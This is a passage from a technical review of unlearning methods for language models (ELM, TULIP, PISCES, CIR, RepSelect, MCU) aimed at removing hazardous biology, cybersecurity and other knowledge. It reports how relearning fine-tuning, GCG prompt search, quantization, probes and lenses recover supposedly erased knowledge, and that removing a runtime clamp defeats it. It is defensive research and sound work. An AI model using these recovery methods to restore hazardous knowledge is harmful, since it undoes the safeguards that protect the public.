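| All three losses | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 11.0 |
| No erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 2.7 |
| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
| Random target in the erase loss | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 10.9 |

ELM's erasure of biology knowledge depends on the novice-to-expert ratio, since a random target barely lowers accuracy there, but for cybersecurity a random target works nearly as well. Without the fluency loss, ELM's text on Zephyr is less predictable than RMU's, so its fluency on that model comes from this loss, which adds training on generated continuations. The two largest models stay fluent without it, which Gandikota and colleagues attribute to more precise internal classifiers in larger models.

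The experiment was repeated with the Harry Potter novels and Llama 2 7B Chat. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 66.4% to 38.3%, compared with 51.0% after RMU and 58.6% after WhoIsHarryPotter, an earlier method built for these books. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 47.0% to 45.3%.

Gandikota and colleagues then trained linear probes on each layer of Zephyr, using Li and colleagues' setup. After ELM, the probes were close to chance at every layer for both biology and cybersecurity. The loss did not use probes or hidden states, so the probes were a held-out test. But RMU had passed the same test, and generative probes still recovered biology knowledge from it.

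The length of the hidden states distinguishes RMU from ELM better. On hazardous text, both methods produce unusual lengths in the early layers. The lengths stay unusual through all later layers after RMU, but return to normal by the middle layers after ELM. From there on, the ELM model's states look more like those of a model reading ordinary text. Someone inspecting the early layers could still tell which subject the developer had removed.

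### Whether an imitated novice is ignorant

The model that imitates a novice still knows the subject. A prefix changes the model's predictions but not its weights, and the novice-to-expert ratio works only because the model can predict which tokens an expert would choose. The resulting target describes what a novice's text looks like. Lee, Foote and colleagues' bilingual model had a better target, the real outputs of a model without the knowledge, and still relearned quickly.

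ELM's answers also differ from those of a model that was never trained on the material. When asked how two families of viruses differ in ways that matter for vaccine development, the edited Zephyr wrote "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant" and then called the topic too dangerous to pursue. A model without the knowledge might make the same bad guess, but it would have less reason to call the topic dangerous. Another answer, about a viral protein, included the question "does the novice writer really not know the connection to EBV", which refers to the persona from the training prompt. The remarks about changing the subject come from the stock sentence in the fluency training, which a developer could replace.

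Training a model away from an expert might teach it to systematically avoid the right answer, as in the Boeing example. Such a model would score below 25% on four-choice questions, and a tester could find the right answer by checking which option it avoided. ELM's scores in the main table are all above 25%, so there is no sign of this on WMDP.

Gandikota and colleagues tested whether the erased knowledge could be recovered, and other researchers have since run harder tests. A Greedy Coordinate Gradient search of more than 5,000 steps found no prompt that made ELM's models write about the erased subjects, whereas the search succeeded on the original models within 200 steps. Fine-tuning ELM's Zephyr model on the forget set raised its accuracy from 29.7% to 42.2% on biology and from 27.2% to 29.4% on cybersecurity, restoring about 36% and 13% of the lost accuracy, respectively. Gandikota and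 colleagues conclude that ELM makes the knowledge harder to recover, but not impossible. Some of the gain may be new learning, since the forget set contains real biology papers.

ELM also damages nearby subjects. Gandikota and colleagues report lower accuracy on the MMLU subjects closest to the erased ones, though the drop on Zephyr was smaller than RMU's, and they list this damage among the method's main limitations. The prompts make it hard to avoid because much of what an expert in bioweapons writes is ordinary virology. A sentence about how a virus copies its genome is more probable from an expert than from a novice, so the ratio suppresses it even though it appears in standard textbooks. A model trained on a corpus without bioweapons would still have learned this material from the textbooks, just as the image classifier trained without pictures of babies could still recognize people.

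## Changing only the layers that look facts up

ELM trains only a few early layers of Zephyr 7B, as one design choice among several. Other researchers build their whole method around localization, which can work only if the model recalls facts in separable steps, so that a developer can change the step that supplies the fact without changing the others.

### How a model recalls a fact

A model that reads "Beats Music is owned by" should continue with "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J produce such answers, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. They describe three steps:

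1. Early MLP blocks add information about the subject to the hidden state of the subject's last token.
2. Attention carries the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pull the right attribute out of the subject's hidden state. A head is one of the parallel units that make up an attention block.

To test the first step, they applied the logit lens to the subject's hidden state and counted how many of the top 50 tokens appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. In the upper-middle layers, nearly half of them did. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP blocks to zero lowered this share in GPT-2 by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention blocks lowered it by less than 30%.

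To study the other steps, they blocked attention from the last token to earlier ones over a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt cut it by 35–45%, at earlier layers. The heads also do more than copy the answer from the subject's hidden state. In GPT-2, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens the lens decoded from that state, and the attention block moved it to first place.

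On this account, a developer who wants to remove a fact should change the first step. If training disables only the heads that extract "historical fiction" for Carmen Montenegro, the model's hidden state for her name still encodes the genre, and a different prompt or a new probe may recover it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a cleaner version of the same process in a narrower task. They gave Pythia 2.8B the names of 1,500 athletes and asked which of three sports each one plays. The first two layers combine the tokens of the name, MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the sport, and a few later attention heads, mainly one in layer 16, read it off. A linear probe built from that head's weights classified the sport with about 90% accuracy by layer 6. The name alone was nearly enough, so the model looks up the sport before it processes any question about it. The lookup stage has no sharp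 end, however. The team's simplified model kept improving as they added layers, so they could have put the end at almost any layer from 4 to 15.

The account also has exceptions. Geva and colleagues found that attention extracted the answer in 68.2% of prompts and MLP blocks in 31.3%, with some overlap. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the attribute, and training only MLP blocks would not change those weights. According to *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024), multilingual models use both attention and MLP blocks for extraction, so editing methods should also target the later MLP blocks.

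### Two ways to look for the fact

The usual way to locate a fact is to see which components affect the answer. Causal tracing runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", then again with random noise added to the subject's token embeddings, which are the vectors that enter the first layer. In a third run, it keeps the noise but restores the original hidden state $v$ at one token and a few adjacent layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, score the result as the fraction of the lost probability that comes back:

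$$\text{effect} = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise}, v) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{original}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise})}$$

In one example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 on the original prompt and 0.001 on the noisy one. If restoring a state raised it to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5. Attribution patching estimates similar effects for all components at once by multiplying the change in each component's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. The estimate is accurate only if the output responds roughly linearly to the change.

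*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) calls both methods output tracing and argues that they are a poor guide to unlearning, because heads that extract the answer and components that format it affect the output directly even if they don't store the fact. For example, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes heads that attend to the words "plays the sport of" and raise the scores of many sports, without favoring the one the athlete plays. These heads help produce the answer but store nothing about individual athletes.

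Guo and colleagues instead try to find the layers that look facts up. For athletes, they train a linear probe at each layer to predict the sport, then select the MLP blocks in the layers where probe accuracy rises quickly. They select layers 2 to 7 of 28 in Gemma-7B, 2 to 8 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, and 2 to 8 of 32 in Llama-3-8B.

Guo and colleagues use path patching on CounterFact because its answers do not fall into a few categories that a probe could learn. Path patching replaces a component's output only in the input of one chosen receiver, whereas ordinary patching replaces it everywhere and so affects every later component. They first patch each head and MLP block along its direct path to the output scores to find the components that extract the answer. They then patch each MLP block along its paths into those components, and count the block as part of the lookup if this changes the gap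 between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one by more than 0.02.

The two approaches select different weights. For 16 CounterFact facts, the components that attribution patching chose include 9.1% of the lookup weights and 60% of the weights in the extracting MLP blocks. The components that causal tracing chose include 36.4% and 30%, respectively, so causal tracing finds part of the lookup stage, particularly in Gemma-2-9B.

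### Where a fact sits and where an edit works

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME, used causal tracing to decide where to edit. It reported that edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where tracing had found the largest effects.

That agreement holds for averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked it fact by fact on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knows. For each fact and layer, they measured how far a ROME edit raised the probability of a new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative ($-0.13$), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in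 edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages overstate the case a little. ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the last layer's failure, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasure, which lowers the probability of the true answer without supplying a new one. Across these tests, the tracing effect explained at most 3.2% more of the variance than the layer did. They concluded that it is better to ignore tracing and always edit an early-to-middle MLP layer.

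Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact but only some do. An edit at one layer can override what another layer contributes. Overriding is enough to correct a chatbot's mistake, but it is a weakness for unlearning because the old fact stays in the model, where the lens attacks of Patil and colleagues could often find it after ROME edits.

Guo and colleagues accept this criticism of output tracing. In their experiments, training only the components it selects often worked no better than training the whole model. But they argue that Hase and colleagues' conclusion does not extend to every way of localizing, because that study tested methods that trace the answer and none that isolates the lookup. Hase and colleagues also judged edits mostly by whether the output changed, while Guo and colleagues judged them by whether the old answer could still be recovered.

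### Training only the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues worked with the two Gemma models and Llama-3-8B. Most of their tasks are edits that replace a fact with a false one:

- For 16 or 64 athletes, training replaces the right sport with one of the other two.
- For every athlete in one sport, training replaces that sport with golf.
- For 16 or 64 CounterFact facts, training replaces the right answer with a wrong one. In one variant, it changes 64 facts in four batches of 16.

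The loss combines ordinary prediction losses on the false answers, on the facts to keep and on general text. The comparisons differ only in which weights are trained. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections contain equal numbers of weights, while one further baseline trains all the MLP blocks and another trains the whole model. The lookup selection for 16 CounterFact facts has about 1.1 billion weights, far more than are changed by methods that confine the change to a few directions within a layer.

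A smaller experiment comes closer to unlearning because it supplies no false answer. It trains the model to lower the probability of "basketball" for every basketball player, then measures accuracy in two formats. In one, the model completes the sentence used in training, and in the other it chooses from football, baseball, basketball and golf.

| Weights trained | Basketball players, sentence, % | Basketball players, multiple choice, % | Other athletes, % | MMLU, % |
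|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |

After attribution patching, the model never completed the sentence with "basketball" but still picked it in three out of four multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup layers removed the answer in both formats and barely affected other knowledge. Guo and colleagues treat lower multiple-choice scores as better, but 11% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model has learned to avoid the right option. The all-MLP baseline, at 27.9%, is closest to chance.

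Editing the lookup layers also gave the best multiple-choice results when training changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes. Only the models edited there carried the new answer over to multiple-choice questions to any real extent, and their accuracy on it was more than 40 points higher than that of models edited at any other selection of layers.

For the relearning test, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned each edited model for 20 steps on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then asked about the other half. Models edited with output tracing recovered up to 63% of the remaining sports, and models edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20%. Guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time, so the models at 20% were probably still giving some of the false answers they had been trained to give.

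The contrast is also weaker than it looks from the two numbers. In their appendix, Guo and colleagues describe four baselines as competitive with the lookup layers on this test: the whole model, all MLP blocks, random MLP blocks and random components. The result is therefore clearer evidence that output tracing does badly than that finding the lookup stage helps. Each test also covers only 8 or 32 athletes per model.

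Relearning was not very informative in the other tasks. When training had changed every athlete in one sport to golf, fine-tuning on half of them restored the right answer for all the rest, whichever weights the edit had changed, because the model only had to infer that the rule had been reversed. On CounterFact, no model regained more than 7%, so the attack was too weak to separate the methods.

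The probe results agree with the multiple-choice results. Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer on athletes whose sports they had not edited, then applied it to the edited athletes. In the models edited with output tracing, the probe still identified the true sport in early layers, with accuracy near 100% at its peak. In the models edited at the lookup layers, it identified the true sport least often and began to identify the false one at earlier layers. This result is not an independent check, however, because Guo and colleagues had chosen the lookup layers based on where a probe of the same kind became accurate. Training those layers to produce a different sport was likely to change what the probe reads. In Gemma-2-9B, three of the broader baselines also did about as well.

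The multiple-choice and relearning tests do not share this problem. Guo and colleagues chose the learning rates and loss weights using only the ordinary training measures, not the recovery tests. They also trained short sequences of input vectors to draw out the true sports, an attack that most models resisted. The clearest exception was Gemma-2-9B, where it recovered over 60% after output tracing and under 40% after training the lookup layers, all MLP blocks or the whole model.

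A developer using the method would have to find the lookup layers by hand for each model and kind of fact. Guo and colleagues chose them from plots of probe accuracy or by setting a threshold for path patching. In the athlete task, they also left out some attention heads that seemed to affect the sport's representation. Neither procedure can be used directly for hazardous biology, which has no short list of possible answers and no single subject token where the lookup should end.

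For the athletes, the hand analysis also selects much the same early-to-middle MLP layers that Hase and colleagues recommend editing without any tracing. The experiments have no baseline that trains the first third of the MLP blocks by default, so they do not show how much the analysis adds to that simple rule.

### A separate layer for every token

*TULIP* (September 2026) argues that no single set of layers suits every fact. It compares a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on all of TOFU's invented authors (the full model) with a retain model that never saw 10 of them. For each token of an answer about those 10, the researchers ran the retain model up to some layer, replaced its hidden state at the last position with the full model's, and let the retain model finish. The retain model predicted 61% of these tokens on its own, since many are ordinary words, and all of them with the replaced state.

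The transplant should work at the top of the network, where the state only has to pass through the output matrix. The earliest layer at which it works is more informative, and this varied widely between tokens. The experiment has one advantage over causal tracing, where the receiving model already knows the fact and its later layers may fill in part of the answer. The retain model can't do that, so the missing information must come from the transplanted state.

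*TULIP* defines the boundary for a token as the earliest layer from which the transplant works at every later layer. Most developers have no retain model, so the method estimates the boundary with the logit lens:

$$\hat{\ell}(x) = \min\big\{\ell : \text{the lens's top token is } t \text{ at every layer } k \ge \ell\big\}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far and $t$ is the next token of the answer to be forgotten. Suppose the lens reads "historical" at layer 18, "romance" at layer 19 and "historical" from layer 20 to the end. The boundary is then layer 20, because the earlier match did not last. The forget loss acts only at that layer:

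$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\phi(h_{\hat{\ell}(x)}(x)),\, w_t\big)^2\Big]$$

$\phi$ is the model's final rescaling step, $h_{\hat{\ell}(x)}(x)$ is the hidden state at the boundary, and $w_t$ is the row of the output matrix for token $t$. The loss is zero when the hidden state has no component along that row. Its gradient reaches only the layers up to the boundary. A retain term keeps the hidden states on other text close to the original model's at every layer.

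*TULIP* applies its loss at the last token, where the heads deliver the answer, rather than at the subject's name, where the lookup stage that Guo and colleagues target ends. Training could therefore lower the loss by disabling the heads that extract the genre, while the hidden state at Montenegro's name still encodes it. *TULIP* specifies where to apply the loss but not which of the weights below that point should change.

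The method does well on forgetting. The table gives forget quality on TOFU for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three runs. Scores above 0.05 mean no significant difference from the retain model.

| Forget quality | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LUNAR | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| TULIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

TULIP kept accuracy on other questions at or near the top in all three columns. It did not lead in every setting, scoring 0.16 to LUNAR's 0.37 on Llama 3.2 3B with 20 authors. Its answers also look like those of the retain model, which never read about the authors. Asked to name a geology writer born in Karachi, the TULIP model and the retain model invented the same wrong name. The RMU model gave the correct name, and the LUNAR model replied that the name was not provided.

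The gain comes partly from choosing the layer per token. Applying the same loss at one fixed layer for all tokens gave lower forget quality, even at the best layer, and so did moving the loss a few layers above or below each token's boundary. Using the per-token layer also raised forget quality for other methods, from 0.09 to 0.39 for RMU and from 0.39 to 0.55 for NPO. NPO's score on other questions rose from 0.86 to 0.95. Each of these comparisons is based on a single run.

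On WMDP, TULIP lowered Zephyr's accuracy from 42.7% to 26.7% on cybersecurity and from 64.7% to 37.0% on biology. Unlearning biology also lowered its MMLU accuracy by about six points. In the same comparison, RMU lowered accuracy only to 34.9% on cybersecurity and 45.2% on biology, much weaker than its original results. One reason may be that the retain text was similar to the forget text, which made unlearning harder for every method. Another possible reason is that the search for RMU's best layer covered only layers 20 to 25, where Dang and colleagues had found that RMU has little effect in Zephyr.

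Forget quality stayed high when the researchers paraphrased the questions (0.81) or rounded the weights to 8 bits (0.92). Rounding to 4 bits lowered it to 0.30, below RMU (0.35) and LUNAR (0.45). The researchers suspect that a change along a single direction is too small to survive 4-bit rounding. They report no relearning test and no probe trained on the unlearned model.

One of their side experiments suggests that such a probe would be worth training. The logit lens located the boundary better than two lenses that need training. They guess that the trained lenses predict the answer before the model has finished forming it. If so, the answer is already readable in layers below the one where TULIP applies its loss.

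## Confining changes to features or subspaces tied to the forgotten knowledge

Training only the lookup layers still changes whole MLP blocks, which the model also uses for other subjects. A narrower edit would change only the directions within a layer that carry the unwanted knowledge. Some researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, which splits hidden states into interpretable features. Others decompose a matrix of hidden states or gradients and avoid editing directions that the model also uses for ordinary text.

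### Suppressing features while the model runs

A single coordinate of a hidden state usually responds to several unrelated subjects, so changing it affects all of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_f m_f\, w_f$$

Each feature $f$ has a fixed vector $w_f$ and an activation $m_f$. On any given token, most features have an activation of zero. One SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000 features, of which about 59 are active on a typical token. Training uses no labels, so researchers infer what a feature stands for from the text that activates it.

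Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, describe a feature in layer 9 of Gemma 2B that responds to text about natural selection, mutation and fitness. Whenever it was active, they replaced its activation $m_f$ with a fixed negative number $-c$, which moves the hidden state by $-(m_f + c)\,w_f$, where $w_f$ is the feature's direction. On a WMDP question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats, the original model gave the right option a probability above 0.99. Setting the activation to zero had no effect. The answer began to change when the activation was set between $-10$ and $-15$, and at about $-20$ the model gave a wrong option a probability above 0.99. That is almost twice the size of the feature's highest natural activation on the WMDP questions, 10.88. Across all 24 orderings of the four options, the edited model was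 right 5 times, close to the 6 expected from guessing.

To remove more than one topic, Farrell and colleagues discarded every feature active on more than 1% of the retain text, ranked the rest by how often they were active on the forget text, and clamped the top 10, 20 or 50. On Gemma 2 2B, this lowered WMDP biology accuracy about as much as RMU did. It harmed performance on unrelated exam questions more than RMU did, but harmed prediction of ordinary web text less.

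They also tested whether the SAE removes knowledge or only detects the subject and then disrupts the model with a large vector, as RMU appears to do. They kept the original features as detectors but pushed the hidden states along the vectors of randomly chosen features. This worked much worse on Gemma 2 2B, so the direction mattered in that model. It worked just as well on the older Gemma 2B, which suggests that the SAE served mainly as a detector there. The clamp, like an eraser that runs as an extra step, protects only a hosted model, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

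### Removing features from the weights

PISCES moves the edit into the weights. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that an MLP block's output is a weighted sum $\sum_i a_i v_i$. Each neuron $i$ has a fixed vector $v_i$, stored in the weights, and an activation $a_i$ that depends on the input. The method has four steps:

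1. Collect words typical of the concept. For the culture of Greece, the researchers picked "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens" and added close relatives such as "Griechenland".
2. Multiply every SAE feature's vector by the model's output matrix, and keep the features whose highest- or lowest-scoring tokens include several of these words. A person then discards mixed features, such as one that lists Greece alongside Austria and Italians.
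3. Run the SAE on each neuron's vector $v_i$ to get the activation $m_f^i$ of each chosen feature $f$. Select the neurons where $m_f^i \ge \tau\,\hat m_f$, where $\hat m_f$ is the feature's highest activation over all neurons and $\tau$ is a threshold.
4. In the selected neurons, set the activation to $-\mu\,\hat m_f$, rebuild the vector from its features, and store it in place of the old one.

Suppose $\hat m_f = 5$, $\tau = 0.5$ and $\mu = 4$. A neuron with an activation of 3 is above the threshold of 2.5, so its activation becomes $-20$. The neuron used to add $3w_f$ to the hidden state and now subtracts $20w_f$. The smallest $\mu$ that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried was 4, so in their experiments the method reversed the concept rather than just deleting it. Someone with the weights could look for neurons with large reversed components and learn which concept the developer removed.

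The SAE in step 3 learned from whole MLP outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues justify applying it to single neurons' vectors by noting that the outputs are combinations of those vectors. Both therefore lie in the same space, but the SAE may not split a single vector as cleanly as it splits an output.

The researchers erased eleven concepts, one at a time, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. One was Harry Potter, five came from an existing benchmark, and five were new, sensitive concepts. The others included golf, baseball, the Republic of Ireland, the culture of Greece, guns and uranium. For each concept, the models answered 50 open questions, and another language model graded the answers. Similar-domain questions tested related subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. In the relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned the edited model on text about the concept, without sentences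 that might contain an answer. All scores are percentages of the original model's score. Each method used the settings that did best on a separate validation set, out of 100 tried. AlphaEdit, like MEMIT, is a method for editing individual facts.

| % of the original score | Concept questions | Similar domains | MMLU | Concept questions after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B: MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
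| Gemma 2 2B: AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B: ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B: RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B: PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
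| Llama 3.1 8B: PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

PISCES and RMU perform almost equally well on Llama before fine-tuning. After relearning, Llama regains much less accuracy with PISCES than with RMU, but it still regains about 63% of what it had lost. On Gemma, the figure for PISCES is about 43%. The fine-tuning text contained few or no answers, so most of the recovered knowledge was probably still in the weights after unlearning. MEMIT resisted relearning as well as PISCES did on Gemma, but it reduced the model's MMLU score by 43%.

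The results depend on whether the SAE has a clean feature for the concept. Across the eleven concepts on Gemma, the better the chosen features matched the concept, the lower the model's accuracy on it after unlearning (correlation $-0.72$). Removing concepts that needed more features reduced MMLU accuracy more ($-0.64$), probably because rebuilding each vector adds a small error. PISCES did best on golf, baseball and Ireland, and worse on uranium. Another limitation, according to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, is that matching features to output tokens is less reliable in early layers, where Guo and colleagues located the lookup of facts.

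### Why shared directions are a poor place to edit

A developer without an SAE can still ask which directions an update uses. For the weight matrix $W$ of an MLP block, the gradient of the forget loss is a sum over tokens,

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \sum_t g_t\, a_t^\top$$

where $a_t$ is the vector that enters the matrix at token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Much of $a_t$ is the same for many texts. In a small Llama model, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, compared the gradient for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" with the gradients for other facts. It overlapped by 84% with the gradient for another country's capital, and by 7–10% with those for facts such as which element water contains. A plain unlearning step on Paris would therefore damage what the model knows about Madrid.

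Relearning easily restores the directions that unlearning changes most. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, computed the principal components of MLP outputs on the forget set, which are perpendicular directions sorted by how much the outputs vary along them. After gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, most of the change in the outputs lay along the first few components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along the later components.

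Their theory treats the network as linear in small changes to its weights. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$, $T_r$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant, the share of the change that relearning reverses is

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T_r}$$

Suppose one component has variance 10, another has variance 0.1, and $cT_r = 0.3$. Relearning reverses 95% of the change along the first and 3% along the second. An attacker who takes a hundred times as many steps would also reverse 95% along the second, so by this formula minor components slow relearning but don't prevent it. Xiao and colleagues separately argue that more steps may not help, because they expect minor components to encode details of individual texts, so the gradients from an attacker's different texts would cancel out along those components.

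### CIR filters the update

Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), a 2025 method by Sondej and Yang, removes the dominant components of both $a$ and $g$ before multiplying them. Xiao and colleagues model it as

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,(P_g\, g)(P_a\, a)^\top$$

where $P_a$ and $P_g$ are projections that delete the dominant directions and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Take $a = (10, 1)$ and $g = (4, 1)$, and suppose the first coordinate of each is the dominant one. Leaving out the factor $-\eta$, filtering changes the update as follows:

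$$\begin{pmatrix} 40 & 4 \\ 10 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix would shift the output of ordinary text with $a = (10, 0)$ by $(400, 100)$, while the second would not shift it at all. The second matrix still shifts the forget text's output by $(0, 1)$. This remaining update is tiny, so the developer can take much larger steps.

CIR needs a forget loss to filter. Sondej and Yang's own loss, MLP Breaking, pushes each MLP output $h$ toward being orthogonal to the original output $h_o$:

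$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \max\Big(0,\; \frac{\langle h(t),\, h_o(t)\rangle}{\|h_o(t)\|^2}\Big)\Big]$$

Unlike the circuit-breaker loss, this loss does not fall when training adds a long vector perpendicular to the original output, so training has to remove part of that output to lower it.

### RepSelect and eliciting a tendency first

RepSelect, by Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, filters a single large update instead of many small ones. It first trains a low-rank adapter on the forget set for one pass to strengthen the tendency that the developer wants to remove. This step helps when the model rarely shows the tendency by default. If a model rarely flatters anyone, for example, its hidden states on the forget set may not contain the flattery that the update should remove. RepSelect then computes the gradient with the adapter in place, and the developer discards the adapter.

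With the adapter active, RepSelect adds up the gradient of the negated prediction loss over the whole forget set, which gives one matrix $G$ for each MLP weight matrix. A singular value decomposition splits $G$ into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength $\lambda_i$. RepSelect takes the strongest 512 and shrinks the component of $G$ along each of them:

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\Big)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i$$

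Here $v_i$ is the $i$-th input direction and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the $k$ strengths. The same operation on the output side gives the filtered matrix $G'$. The developer then updates the weights once, with $W \leftarrow W - \alpha G'$.

Suppose the strengths are 50, 5 and 1. Filtering the input side multiplies them by $1/50$, $1/5$ and 1, so all three become 1. Filtering the output side multiplies by the same factors again, which leaves 0.02, 0.2 and 1, so the direction that was strongest is now the weakest.

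Sondej and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The forget sets covered hazardous biology, cybersecurity, facts about ten famous people, advice on abusing animals, and sycophancy. Every method had to stop once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted from the original model's by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01. The standard attack fine-tuned the unlearned model for 10 epochs on held-out data of the same kind. The score is the highest probability per token that the model then gave to correct (or harmful) answers.

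The table shows the biology results for Llama, with NPO as the best of the other methods:

| Probability per answer token, % | Original | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on related hazardous facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning only outside the 512 strongest directions | – | – | 2.7 |

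In all 15 combinations of model and forget set, RepSelect lowered the score after fine-tuning by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of the other methods. The ratios are large partly because the other methods removed almost none of the target knowledge within the limit on drift. Relaxing the limit did not close the gap. On Llama and biology, the other methods stayed above 11% at every limit up to 0.3, while RepSelect fell to 0.5%, though by then the model had also lost a good deal of general knowledge. The gap was smaller on written answers, where word overlap with the correct answer after the attack was 16.9% for RepSelect, 25.2% for NPO and 28.3% for the original model.

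The effect on tendencies is weaker. For animal abuse, RepSelect lowered the probability per token by about 13% after the attack. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds, leaving a 50-token answer with about 0.1% of its original probability. But any exact 50-token answer is already very unlikely, and a model can word harmful advice in many ways, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it would give such advice. Leaving out the elicitation step reduced the gain by 14–66% on animal abuse, sycophancy and famous people but made no difference on WMDP, where the model shows its knowledge without being prompted to.

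Sondej and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks. In the first, the attacker estimates RepSelect's strong directions from its own data and applies the same shrinking to its own updates, so that fine-tuning works where RepSelect made its changes. On Llama and biology, this raised the probability from 1.7% to 2.3%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 3.3%. The second, shown in the last row of the table, removes the 512 strongest directions and tries three step sizes. Both attacks confine the attacker to directions in which fine-tuning learns slowly, so it is not surprising that they did worse than unrestricted fine-tuning. The first attack also recovered little against any other method, which suggests that the attack itself is weak.

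RepSelect's unlearning also held up when prompts included five worked examples. These raised NPO's score on biology from 0.139 to 0.511, about the original model's level, while RepSelect's stayed at 0.001. Sondej and colleagues call this score accuracy in one place and the probability of the correct answer's tokens in another. If it is accuracy on four-option questions, 0.001 is far below chance, so the model must be avoiding the right option.

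### MCU filters the loss

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), the method of Xiao and colleagues, leaves the update alone and changes what the loss measures. Before training, it collects the original model's hidden states or MLP outputs on the forget set. It then computes their average direction $v_0$ and their top $K-1$ principal components, and subtracts all of these from every vector:

$$\mathcal{P}_\perp(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k$$

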